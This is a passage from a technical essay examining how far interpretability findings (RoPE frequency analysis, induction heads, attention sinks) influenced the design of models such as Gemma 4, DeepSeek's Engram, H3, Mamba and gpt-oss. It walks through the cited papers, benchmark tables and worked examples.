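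*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) examined how Gemma 7B, an earlier Google model, uses the different speeds. The researchers gave the model ten quotations from Shakespeare and measured the length of each arrow, which limits how much the pair can affect the attention score. The slow pairs had the longest arrows on average. The fast pairs mattered mainly in the first and last layers, where some heads, including a previous-token head, attended purely by position. The researchers proved that a head can't reliably attend to the previous token without position information, and that RoPE makes this possible.

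Slow pairs barely turn between neighbouring tokens, so Barbero and colleagues suggested that the model uses them to match meaning regardless of distance. Over a long text, however, the small turns add up. At the standard setting, even the slowest pair completes about two full turns in 128,000 tokens, which could make a good match look like a bad one. The proposed fix, p-RoPE, rotates only a fraction p of the pairs and leaves the slowest ones unrotated.

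They tested it by training models with 2 billion parameters on texts of up to 8,000 tokens. Lower perplexity is better:

| Pairs that rotate | Perplexity on Wiki | Perplexity on FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| All (ordinary RoPE) | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Fastest 75% | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest 25% | 4.530 | 6.511 |

Rotating 75% of the pairs helped slightly on one dataset and made practically no difference on the other. Rotating only 25% did worse than ordinary RoPE on both.

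Gemma 4 uses p-RoPE, with p set to 25%, in its global layers, which attend to the whole text. The Gemma team cites Barbero and colleagues and lists three of them (Federico Barbero, Alex Vitvitskyi and Petar Veličković) among the model's contributors. The finding came first, then the proposal, then the released model, and some of the same people worked on all three.

Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* instead lists p-RoPE among the measures for handling long texts efficiently, and claims that the global cache shrinks by up to 37.5%. It does not mention leaving slow pairs unrotated so that the model can match meaning.

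The report doesn't explain the 37.5% figure, but simple arithmetic gives the same number. The global layers of the larger Gemma 4 models use the same vector as key and value. RoPE rotates keys but not values, so a fully rotated key would differ from its value throughout, and a simple cache would have to store both. If only a quarter of the key is rotated, the other three quarters are identical to the value and need storing only once. The cache then holds 1.25 vectors per token instead of 2, a saving of 37.5%. If 75% of the pairs were rotated, the saving would be only 12.5%.

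Memory would therefore explain why Google chose a setting that did worse in the original test. That test doesn't show whether the choice was bad, because Barbero and colleagues expected the main benefit on much longer texts, which they lacked the resources to try. Gemma 4's results don't show this either, because Google also changed many other things between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, the largest Gemma 4 model scored 96.4 at 128,000 tokens, against 66.0 for Gemma 3 27B.

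The memory saving doesn't fully explain the position scheme. The report describes the same scheme for the whole Gemma 4 family, but the two smallest models don't reuse keys as values, so they can't save memory this way. Google may also have wanted better quality on long texts, or may just have kept one design throughout.

It's also unclear how much would have been different without the study. DeepSeek puts position information in only 64 dimensions of each vector, and cites the original RoPE paper for this, not Barbero and colleagues. It stores those dimensions at higher precision than the rest, so limiting rotation saves memory there too. Engineers looking for savings could therefore have arrived at partial rotation without the study. The study added advice on which pairs to leave unrotated. In the small test, leaving the slowest quarter unrotated gave a perplexity on Wiki about 0.4% lower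 than leaving the fastest quarter unrotated.

Gemma 4's use of p-RoPE nearly meets the standard for insight first. An interpretability study clearly produced the technique, and Google clearly adopted it. But Google doesn't give the study's findings as its reason, and no published training comparison shows that p-RoPE made Gemma 4 better.

### DeepSeek's Engram memory

Interpretability plays a more visible part in the work on Engram, the lookup memory in V4.1-Flash. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Engram eight months before that model's release. Most of the team works at DeepSeek.

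Engram uses the last two or three tokens to look up learned vectors in a very large table. The lookup depends only on the text, so the system can fetch the vectors in advance from cheaper memory. A gate then compares k, a vector computed from the fetched vectors, with the model's current state, h. With h and k normalised, the gate is α = σ(h·k/√d), where d is their dimension and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the fetched information by α and adds it to the residual stream, so an entry that doesn't fit the context has little effect.

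Cheng and colleagues motivate the design partly with an example from Patchscopes, an interpretability method that translates a model's internal vectors into words. As the model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales", the vector for the last token first represents Wales as a country. It represents a royal title by the fourth layer, and Diana herself only at the sixth. Cheng and colleagues argue that the model uses several layers to rebuild something it could have looked up.

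Engram's designers also had other grounds for the idea. Much ordinary text consists of names and stock phrases, and older language models did well just by counting short sequences of words. Several teams, including one in 2022, had already added tables of such sequences to neural networks. Someone could have proposed Engram without any research on what early layers do.

The team settled most of the details by comparing training runs. It first tested ways to divide a fixed number of parameters between Engram and the experts in the mixture-of-experts layers. The best results came from giving Engram 20 to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any one token. In the larger of two experiments, this reduced the prediction error on new text from 1.7248 to 1.7109.

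Cheng and colleagues next varied Engram's position in a smaller, 12-layer model. One module in layer 2 reduced the error from 1.808 to 1.770, and the benefit shrank as they moved it deeper. Splitting the same memory between layers 2 and 6 reduced the error slightly further, to 1.768. The advantage of an early position fits the Patchscopes example, and they cite interpretability work to explain it, but they found the position by testing all twelve layers.

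In a comparison of two 27-billion-parameter models with equal computing budgets, Engram raised the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, from 57.4 to 60.4. It also raised the score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, from 50.9 to 55.9, and on one test of finding several facts in a long text from 84.2 to 97.0.

Cheng and colleagues used interpretability methods to explain these gains. With LogitLens, which turns the vectors at any layer into predictions of the next token, they found that the Engram model's early layers were closer to its final answer than the ordinary model's were to its own. They also used CKA, which measures how similar two networks' representations are, and found that layer 5 of the Engram model most closely matched about layer 12 of the ordinary one. They concluded that Engram works like added depth because it frees early layers for harder problems.

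The evidence only partly supports that conclusion. The CKA comparison used the last tokens of names, where a table of short phrases should help most, so it doesn't show that layers are free for reasoning on other text. A separate test does show that Engram stores facts. When the team switched it off in the finished model, performance fell to 29% of its previous level on a trivia test, but only to 93% on one reading test.

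Internal analysis therefore appears both as a motive before the design and as an explanation after it. Readers can't tell from the paper how important the motive was at the time. One slight hint that the depth explanation became more important later is that Cheng and colleagues present the gains in reasoning as more surprising than the gains in knowledge. They would have expected the reasoning gains if they had mainly wanted to free layers for reasoning.

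The design changed little in V4.1-Flash. The released model has 196 billion Engram parameters, which make up about 27% of the parameters idle for any one token, close to the ratio from the experiments. DeepSeek dropped a small component because its slight benefit didn't justify the complexity. It kept Engram in the second and fifteenth layers, as in the 27-billion-parameter model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains this placement only as a way to balance memory between groups of chips during training, whereas the earlier paper explained it by both model quality and the time needed to fetch data.

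### What the reports leave out

Stated reasons are good evidence of what engineers thought worth telling readers, but weaker evidence of where their ideas came from. A technical report is mainly meant to describe a model and show how well it performs, so its writers have no particular need to say who suggested a change or what they had been reading. The type of change can also affect which reason is usually given. Anyone who shrinks a cache will mention memory, whatever made them think the model would work with a smaller one.

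The reports also leave out most failed ideas. DeepSeek mentions a few options it rejected, such as number formats that were more accurate but supported by less hardware. It doesn't list the architectures it tried and abandoned. If engineers tried ten suggestions from interpretability and one worked, their report would probably mention only that one. The same would be true of suggestions from elsewhere, so the reports can't show whether interpretability is a better or worse source of ideas than trial and error.

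The biggest omission is closed models, which people can use only through a company's own service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines them as models whose users can see the input and output text but not the procedure that connects them. The paper argues that the extra information companies provide doesn't generally solve the problems this secrecy causes for researchers. The leading closed laboratories have the strongest models and publish almost nothing about architecture. Google's Gemma report reproduces a June 2026 ranking based on blind votes by human raters. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with the entries for its architecture and size left blank, and the best open-weight model came 15th.

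It's hard to tell which way this silence biases the evidence. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have interpretability researchers as well as engineers who train models, so they may use findings without publishing them. But closed laboratories also keep secret the ordinary changes that reduce memory and computing use. If they have many more of those, interpretability's share of their reasons could be no larger than it is in the open reports. Fear of speeding up AI development probably makes the published record understate interpretability's influence, because researchers with that fear have the most reason to withhold the findings that engineers would find most useful.

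## Induction heads and the design of recurrent language models

DeepSeek and Google kept attention in every layer and made it more efficient. Other companies have replaced most attention layers with recurrent ones. The most cited case of an interpretability finding shaping an architecture involves H3 and Mamba, two influential recurrent layers whose designers gave induction heads as part of their reasoning. The documents support this account well for H3 and partly for Mamba. But many of the recurrent layers in today's large models come mainly from another line of work, which had its own recall tests before anyone had described induction heads.

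Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A recurrent layer updates a memory of fixed size at each token, so its computation only doubles. State space models, a prominent kind of recurrent layer in 2022, follow the rule x_t = Ax_{t−1} + Bu_t and y_t = Cx_t + Du_t, where u is the input, x the memory and y the output. Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D, which at that time stayed the same for every token. These models did very well on audio and time series but trailed transformers on text, often by several points of perplexity.

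### From induction heads to H3

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, who gave safety as their purpose, published their study of induction heads in March 2022. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that the models' ability to learn from the prompt improved abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point, the improvement moved too. This gave people designing other architectures a reason to care whether their models could do the simple thing induction heads do, which is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

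In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (December 2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues studied why state space models were worse than attention at language. They tested small two-layer models on two artificial tasks drawn from the work on induction heads. In the first, the model sees a string of letters containing a special marker and, when the marker reappears, must produce the letter that followed it before. In the second, associative recall, the model sees several pairs of keys and values and must produce the value for a given key. The first task is called "induction head", but the second is closer to what an induction head does, because the token to look up varies.

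Attention scored 100% on both tasks. Among existing state space models, S4D scored 35.6% on the first and 86.0% on the second, and Gated State Spaces scored 6.8% and 78.0%. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember a token that comes after a particular event and to compare tokens across the sequence. They designed the H3 layer to do both, and it scored 100% on the first task and 99.8% on the second.

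H3 computes a query Q, a key K and a value V for each token, as attention does, and combines them as

output = Q ⊙ Diag(Shift(K) ⊙ V),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. Shift and Diag are both state space models. Shift is a short memory that moves its contents along one place at each token, so it can supply the previous token's key. Diag is a long memory that can hold information for the rest of the text.

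### One recall, step by step

Fu and colleagues also worked out by hand a set of weights with which a single H3 layer solves associative recall. Each possible key gets its own head. Take the sequence "a 2 b 5 a", after which the right answer is 2, and consider the head for "a". Its key and query are 1 when the current token is "a" and 0 otherwise. Its value is the digit itself, or 0 for a letter. (The original construction writes values in binary, but plain numbers are easier to follow.)

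| Token | Key from one step earlier | Value | Key × value | Long memory | Query | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

At the second token, the short memory supplies a 1 because the previous token was "a", so the first multiplication lets the 2 into the long memory. At the fourth token, the previous token was "b", so the multiplication turns the 5 into 0 and keeps it out. The long memory holds the 2, but the second multiplication hides it until "a" appears again and the query becomes 1. The head for "b" stores the 5 but outputs nothing at the end, because the last token isn't "b".

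The short memory does the job of a previous-token head, and the multiplication by the query does the matching that an induction head does in a transformer. But an induction head can search the whole text when information is needed, whereas H3 has to select what to store as it processes the text. The hand-built solution also needs a head for every key, which is practical for four keys but not for the vocabulary of a real language. Its long memory also adds new values to old ones instead of replacing them, so if "a" were later followed by 7, the head in the table would hold 9.

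### What H3 gained

H3 meets the standard for insight coming first. The finding about induction heads came nine months earlier, and Fu and colleagues write that studies of the mechanisms inside transformers informed both the layer and their choice of tasks. They also describe H3 as "loosely inspired by linear attention", a variant of attention that drops the softmax and keeps a running sum of keys multiplied by values. H3's multiplications come from linear attention, and Fu and colleagues note that they resemble the gates in much older recurrent networks.

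To measure the benefit on real text, the team trained models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens with the same settings. It also tried versions that kept two ordinary attention layers. The perplexities were:

| Main layer | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | Not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

A transformer scored 20.6. Without attention, the new layer improved the score by 3 points over Gated State Spaces, which closed most of the gap to the transformer. When both recurrent models were given two attention layers, the improvement was only 0.2 points, presumably because the attention layers could do the recalling themselves. This matters because nearly all the recurrent models that companies now build at scale keep some attention. Work on Gated State Spaces had also already combined recurrent layers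 with attention.

Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a standard collection of text, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. This is weaker evidence about the layer than the small comparison, because another group had trained GPT-Neo with its own recipe. At 1.3 billion parameters, the hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. H3 did badly on practical tasks without any attention. A pure H3 model with 125 million parameters averaged 40.4% on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tests, while the hybrid averaged 53.9%.

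### Hyena, and a test that was too easy

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3 two months later, in February. Hyena alternates multiplications with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over all the preceding tokens, and can repeat the pair any number of times. H3 is the case with two repetitions. Hyena's designers relied on recall and induction tasks, which they described as "grounded in" mechanistic interpretability, to identify three properties of attention that a replacement should keep: it changes its behaviour with the input, can reach any earlier token, and does not need more parameters for longer texts. The step from two repetitions to many was instead inspired by a family of fast algorithms for multiplying matrices.

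The designers also made the recall task harder, with sequences of up to 131,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 30. Hyena still scored 97.2%, while H3 scored 0.6%. On the Pile, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters reached a perplexity of 9.2 and used about a fifth less compute than a transformer, which reached 9.1. It looked as though a model that passed the recall test would handle language about as well as a model with attention.

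In *Zoology* (December 2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 models on the same data, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found that the best convolutional designs still trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. To find the source of the gap, they separated out tokens that a model could predict by recalling something earlier in the text. If an article has already mentioned "Tim Rice", for instance, another "Tim" makes "Rice" likely. They put a token in this group if it was the second word of a pair that had already appeared in the text and was rare enough in the training data that the model probably hadn't memorised it.

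Only 6.4% of tokens fit this description, but they accounted for 82% of the average gap. On these tokens, a 70-million-parameter attention model had a perplexity of 2.41, while a Hyena model 20 times its size had 3.43.

Hyena and H3 had passed recall tests almost perfectly because the tests required only one lookup, at a fixed place, from a tiny vocabulary. Ordinary text requires many lookups at unpredictable distances. Arora and colleagues devised a test called multi-query associative recall, in which the model must give the value paired with each key that reappears, and used a vocabulary of 8,192. Attention solved it with vectors of 64 numbers at every length they tried, up to 512 tokens. To exceed 90% accuracy, the convolutional models needed vectors with at least as many numbers as the text had tokens. They also proved that a recurrent model's memory must grow with the number of pairs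 it has to recall.

A little attention in the right places fixed most of the problem. Arora and colleagues took a simple convolutional model with about 360 million parameters and added attention to three layers, in several versions:

| Model | Overall perplexity | Perplexity on recall tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention throughout | 9.44 | 1.98 |
| Convolution only | 11.01 | 5.98 |
| Attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 |
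| Attention only at repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 |
| Full attention in three layers | 8.59 | 1.95 |

The failure with random tokens shows that the benefit didn't come just from having a few attention computations somewhere. Earlier hybrids had worked, but their designers had not explained why a recurrent model needed attention at all. This explanation came after those hybrids were built, but it may have encouraged later teams to keep some attention.

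Arora and colleagues credit mechanistic interpretability as an inspiration, but their central measurement compares models' errors on different tokens, which an engineer could do without looking inside a model or knowing about induction heads. The episode is also evidence against treating the original tasks as a reliable guide. The tasks revealed a real weakness, but designers who optimised for them produced models that passed the tasks and still had that weakness.

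### Mamba's stated reasons

Mamba appeared the same month, and Orgad and colleagues base their claim on it. They write that induction heads provided a mechanism for in-context learning that earlier state space models lacked, and so directly influenced Mamba's "selective state updates". The updates are selective because the matrices B and C, and a step size that controls how fast the memory changes, depend on the current token. This lets the layer store information from some tokens and ignore others.

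In the introduction to *Mamba*, Gu and Dao say they built the selection mechanism on "intuition based on important synthetic tasks such as selective copy and induction heads". They use the two tasks to argue that a model with fixed matrices can't select which information to keep. At least in their published account, the induction task both motivated the design and tested it, and Orgad and colleagues are right that there was an influence.

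"Directly influencing" still overstates the role of the induction task, since selective copying fits Mamba's selection mechanism better. Selective copying tests selection by requiring a model to reproduce certain tokens in order and ignore the filler scattered between them. It descends from older memory tests for recurrent networks, and Gu and Dao note that a version had already appeared under another name. In their experiments, replacing fixed matrices with selective ones raised accuracy on this task from 18.3% to 97.0% in a plain model, and from 57.0% to 99.7% in one built like H3. The short recall tasks of 2022 had not required selection, since H3 solved them with fixed matrices. Selection helped on the induction task when sequences were very long. Mamba remained perfect in the million-token test, while no other method worked beyond twice its training length.

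The exact form of the mechanism has a third source. Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case their layer reduces to

new memory = (1 − g) × old memory + g × input,

where the layer computes g, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. When g is near 0 the layer keeps its memory and ignores the token, and when g is near 1 it forgets everything and stores the token. This is the gate of classical recurrent networks. Gu and Dao say that they chose the details of the step size because of this connection.

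Gu and Dao had also tried a varying step size before 2023, in a 2020 paper. They explain in their 2023 paper that designers had kept to fixed matrices because these allow a fast training method that selection rules out. Much of the paper therefore describes a new algorithm that keeps the model's memory in the fastest part of the chip. Knowing about induction heads would have been of little use without that algorithm, which gave designers good reason to try gates they had known about for decades.

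Mamba's basic block combines H3's with the feed-forward layer of a transformer, so Mamba also indirectly inherited part of whatever H3 drew from induction heads. Tri Dao helped design both models and also worked on Hyena, and Christopher Ré of Stanford co-wrote the papers on H3, Hyena and the recall gap. These papers are mostly the work of one circle of colleagues who took up an idea early and kept using it, so they don't show that several separate engineering teams each found interpretability useful.

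### Tests for new architectures

Ré and several of the same colleagues later turned the tasks into a general tool. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) proposed a procedure called MAD, in which designers test an architecture on a set of small tasks before starting a large training run. Each task takes minutes of training. The set includes selective copying, memorisation, compression and three forms of recall.

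The compression task is the one most clearly derived from interpretability research. Researchers had found that early attention layers in language models often gather information from several tokens into one, where a feed-forward layer can use it. In the task, a model must compress a random sequence into a single token from which a feed-forward layer can rebuild it.

To test whether performance on the tasks predicts perplexity, the team trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Architectures that did better on the tasks tended to have lower perplexity for a given amount of computing, especially among architectures of the same kind. Hybrids of different layer types did best, with perplexity up to 20% lower than that of the strongest transformers, convolutional models and recurrent models trained with the same amount of computing.

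In this case, interpretability findings helped designers decide what to measure, and the designers then used the measurements to choose the architecture. This is a real use of interpretability, but it is hard to say how much credit the findings deserve. A good test saves money whatever idea inspired it, and the evidence that these tests work is that their results correlate with those of large training runs. A designer could have assembled a similar set of tests from the older literature on memory, though probably without the compression task.

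### Recall tests before induction heads

Arora and colleagues trace associative recall to models of human memory from 1969 and to the networks John Hopfield proposed in 1982, which retrieve a stored pattern from part of it. In 2014 Alex Graves and colleagues tested their neural Turing machine, a network with a separate memory, on a version of associative recall. In 2016 Jimmy Ba and colleagues did the same with fast weights, a temporary memory that a recurrent network rewrites as it reads. Arora and colleagues describe these older tasks as very similar to the single-lookup recall of later work. Fu and colleagues cite Ba's paper, rather than the induction heads paper, as the source of their associative recall task.

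The work on induction heads gave designers a reason to believe that recall, already an established task, mattered for language. Before 2022, a designer might have regarded it as a puzzle for memory networks. Fu and colleagues justify their tasks by citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that such an operation underlies most learning from prompts.

Another group had already connected recall with efficient attention without that argument. In early 2021, months before Anthropic first described induction heads, Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that linear attention is a form of fast weights. They noticed that its memory only adds, the same flaw that gives 9 in the example above, and tested a remedy on recall tasks. Their remedy was the delta rule, an old method of correcting errors:

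S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t(v_t − S_{t−1}k_t)k_tᵀ.

S is the memory, and S_{t−1}k_t is what it currently returns for the key k_t. The layer subtracts this from the new value v_t and writes the difference, scaled by β_t. Suppose the memory returns 2 for "a" and the text now pairs "a" with 7. With β at 1 and a key of length 1, the layer adds 5, so the memory returns 7. Schlag and his colleagues arrived at this rule from the theory of associative memory, without using any finding about the inside of a trained transformer.

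### Recurrent layers in large models

For a while, none of this seemed to matter much for the largest models. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post by Wache, presented H3 and Hyena as the first real example of a mostly theoretical worry that interpretability could speed up capabilities. Wache took the example seriously but expected the two papers to have little effect on the pace of AI, and thought it unlikely "that this type of architecture ends up being the state of the art". A commenter wrote that other teams had credited interpretability for advances before, but knew of no real advances that had resulted, "especially not any that have persisted with scaling".

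Since then, several companies have built large models in which recurrent layers do most of the work that attention used to do:

| Models | Recurrent layer | Main ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Nemotron 3 | Mamba-2 | H3 and Mamba |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | Delta rule, with a gate from Mamba-2 |
| Moonshot's Kimi Linear | Kimi Delta Attention | Gated DeltaNet, with a finer gate |

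Nemotron-H, from 2025, has up to 56 billion parameters, and only about 8% of its layers are attention layers. Qwen3-Next, from the same year, has 80 billion parameters, and Kimi Linear has 48 billion. Both use three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Alibaba kept this design for Qwen3.5, which has a version with 397 billion parameters, and Moonshot's flagship K3 also has recurrent layers. Developers use recurrent layers mainly because they make models less expensive to run. If three in four layers keep a fixed-size memory, only the fourth needs a key-value cache that grows with the text, so the growing cache is about three quarters smaller.

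Wache's forecast was right about H3 and Hyena, which did not become standard layers in large language models, and pure recurrent models have not displaced the transformer. If "this type of architecture" means recurrent layers in place of most attention, the forecast looks too pessimistic, because some of the strongest open-weight models now use them. But DeepSeek-V4 and Gemma 4 use attention throughout, and the Chinese company MiniMax returned to full attention in its M2 model after building a very large hybrid. The architectures of the leading closed models are secret.

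The commenter's statement was reasonable in 2023 but no longer holds as it stands. Mamba-2 descends from a layer whose designers cited induction heads, and it has stayed in use in models far larger than the largest H3 model, which had 2.7 billion parameters. But the commenter was asking whether interpretability had caused an advance, and the evidence for that is weaker. The case is strongest for Nemotron's layers, because of H3's design and Mamba's stated motive. It is weaker for the Qwen and Kimi layers, because their central rule comes from older work on associative memory. Mamba-2 contributed the gate that lets their memory fade, but gates of that sort long predate interpretability of transformers.

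The tests were adopted more widely than the layers. In 2024, Songlin Yang and colleagues found a way to train delta-rule models efficiently and evaluated them on multi-query recall and the MAD tasks. Moonshot also used multi-query recall to test Kimi Linear. Research on delta-rule models began without induction heads, but it came to rely on tests partly inspired by them.

Without the discovery of induction heads, recurrent hybrids would very probably still exist. Gates, recall tasks, the delta rule and the first hybrids of state space models and attention all had other origins, and companies had a strong reason to keep looking for models that process long texts more efficiently. H3, and therefore Mamba, might have come later or taken another form. A delay of months seems more plausible than one of many years, though nobody can measure it. The Stanford group might have turned to recall anyway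 once it saw where its models were failing.

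## Attention sinks, outlier features and redundant layers in efficiency work

Besides designing new layers, engineers make models cheaper by taking an ordinary transformer and keeping fewer tokens in its cache, using fewer bits for each number, or removing parts of it. Sometimes a change that should be harmless ruins the model, and someone has to examine its internals to find out why. Findings about model internals have had some of their most direct uses in this work, but the people trying to fix the model often made those findings themselves.

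### Why attention needs somewhere to go

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues described attention sinks in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), four years before the pattern got that name. They wanted to know what BERT, an early Google transformer, had learned about language, including grammar. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through it and recorded where its 144 attention heads attended. Some heads followed grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. But in layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to a separator token that only marks where a passage ends. The separator appears twice in 128 tokens, so it would get about 1/64 of the attention if attention were spread evenly.

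Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to the separator was a "no-op", which is what a head does when its function doesn't apply. The head linking objects to verbs attended to the separator when the current word wasn't a noun, and changing the attention on separators barely affected BERT's output. They doubted that the separator was collecting a summary of the passage for other heads to use, because at the separator's own position the heads attended almost entirely to separators and not to the passage.

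The arithmetic of softmax makes some arrangement like this useful. Softmax turns each score s into eˢ and divides it by the sum of eˢ over all the tokens. Suppose a head gives three words the scores −8, −9 and −10, meaning that none of them is relevant:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −8 | −9 | −10 | 0 |
| Softmax over the three words alone | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | Absent |
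| Softmax with the first token included | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.005% | 99.95% |
| Softmax over the three words, with 1 added to the denominator | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.005% | Absent |

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so three bad matches with scores far below 0 share the attention just as three good ones would. If there is also a first token with a score of 0, it gets nearly all of the attention. The head then adds almost nothing to the residual stream if the first token's value vector is close to zero.

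A later experiment supports this explanation. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) describes a one-layer model trained to act only at a trigger token. At every other position, the model put nearly all its attention on the first token. When the researchers replaced softmax with a function whose outputs need not add up to one, the model did about as well and developed no sink.

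### From compression trouble to a learned sink

Engineers at the chip company Qualcomm found the same pattern while trying to run transformers with 8-bit numbers, which outlier features made difficult. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) traced the outliers in BERT and found that more than 97% occurred at separators, full stops and commas, where some heads also placed nearly all of their attention.

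In the explanation Bondarenko and colleagues proposed, a head can do nothing only if the separator's score is far above all the others. Normalisation shrinks large values before they reach the head, so the previous feed-forward layer has to produce enormous ones to create a big enough gap. Since softmax never gives exactly zero, training keeps pushing the values higher. They cite the "no-op" idea from 2019 as consistent with what they saw. This reads as support for an explanation they had already reached through the outliers, though they may have had the idea in mind all along.

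"Quantizable Transformers" proposed two remedies for outlier features. One stretches the softmax weights slightly and cuts them off at zero, so that an attention head can ignore a token completely. In the paper's best setting, any weight below about 3% becomes zero. The other multiplies the head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. When the gate is close to 0, the head does almost nothing.

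A month later, the programmer Evan Miller proposed a simpler change in *Attention Is Off By One* (Miller, 2023), which was to add 1 to the softmax denominator, as in the last row of the table above. This works like an invisible token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zeros. Miller had been reading about compression and called the Qualcomm paper the best analysis of the outliers. He dismissed the gate because it would add millions of parameters, although the basic version for BERT needed fewer than 10,000. He had run no experiments on his own proposal but said he was 99.44% sure that it would fix the outliers.

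The name "attention sink" comes from a third group, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), who wanted chatbots to run indefinitely. Keeping only the most recent tokens stops the key-value cache from growing but makes the model perform badly. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* reported that Llama-2-13B's perplexity on a book rose to 5,158 when the cache held just the latest 1,024 tokens. The group plotted Llama 2's attention and saw that, above the bottom two layers, heads attended heavily to the first tokens. Deleting those tokens removes a large part of the softmax denominator and so distorts all the remaining weights.

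StreamingLLM permanently keeps the first four tokens in the cache along with the most recent ones. This lowered perplexity to 5.40. Replacing the four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered much more than their meaning. StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times as fast as recomputing the recent window for each new token, the only other method with acceptable quality. It doesn't give a model a longer memory. In a question-answering test, accuracy dropped to zero when the answer was too far back to be in the cache.

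Xiao and colleagues say the plots and the softmax explanation inspired their method. Someone could also have found it by trial and error, keeping a few early tokens and watching the perplexity recover. Chi Han and colleagues arrived at a similar attention pattern at about the same time through a theoretical study of why models fail on long texts, and researchers working on image models independently found tokens that absorb attention. Xiao and colleagues cite the Qualcomm paper and Miller but not the 2019 study of BERT, so the interpretability researchers who first described the pattern seem to have had little direct influence on the method.

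By the time of the published version, several widely used programs for running models had adopted StreamingLLM, including Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Hugging Face's Transformers. Xiao and colleagues also wanted to change how developers train models. They trained three small models and tested each with a cache of one initial token and 1,023 recent ones. The ordinary model had a perplexity of 18.49, the one with Miller's softmax had 19.90, and the one with a dedicated, learned sink token had 18.01. They recommended adding such a token to every future model.

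### Learned sinks in released models

Two years later, OpenAI used a closely related mechanism in its open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each attention head has a learned bias in the softmax denominator. This replaces Miller's 1 with eᵇ, where b is learned separately for each head. The card describes the mechanism as "similar to" off-by-one attention and attention sinks, and cites the sources of both. It explains that the bias lets a head attend to no tokens, but reports no training comparison.

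The learned sink nearly meets the standard for insight first, because the internal finding came before it and the stated reason for it matches that finding. However, the word "similar" leaves unclear whether OpenAI's engineers built on the earlier work or designed the bias for their own reasons and noted the resemblance.

A later comparison makes it easier to judge the benefit. Half of the attention layers in gpt-oss see only the latest 128 tokens. In a longer text, the first token is out of their reach, so they have no fixed place to put surplus attention. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash uses the same window in 39 of its 48 layers. For Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), engineers trained 32-billion-parameter test models on 250 billion tokens and measured their knowledge (MMLU), reasoning (BBH) and school mathematics (GSM8K):

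| Attention in the test model | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer sees the whole text | 57.3 | 54.7 | 34.2 |
| Most layers see 128 tokens, no learned sink | 54.9 | 52.4 | 36.9 |
| Most layers see 128 tokens, with a learned sink | 58.3 | 56.1 | 36.9 |

Short attention windows lowered scores on MMLU and BBH, and adding the learned sink raised them above their original levels. The sink made no difference to GSM8K scores. Short windows also reduce the cache nearly sixfold on long texts, so a parameter that makes them safe to use is very useful. Xiaomi's engineers adopted the sink because it worked in their tests. The company says that it followed the gpt-oss design and that the theory of attention sinks is still unsettled.

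MiniMax tried the same parameter and left it out. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a system where each token attends to a few selected blocks of text, which can include the first block. In a pilot model with 10 billion parameters, the learned sink did not consistently improve perplexity, and the first token still received much of the attention in several heads. This fits the idea that a learned sink is most useful in layers that can't reach the first token, although the two companies' models differ in many other ways.

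MiniMax's engineers had also used the finding by initially forcing the selector to include the first block, as a precaution to stabilise early training. They later dropped the rule because the model learned to select that block anyway and removing the rule had little effect on quality.

*DeepSeek-V4* cites both OpenAI and the StreamingLLM paper for the "trick of attention sink", so at least one of its acknowledged sources was another company's model. Engineers can copy a successful design without knowing or believing the finding behind it. A finding can therefore affect many models after a single team has used it, but the later adoptions aren't separate evidence that engineers draw on interpretability.

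### Qwen's gate and the vanishing sinks

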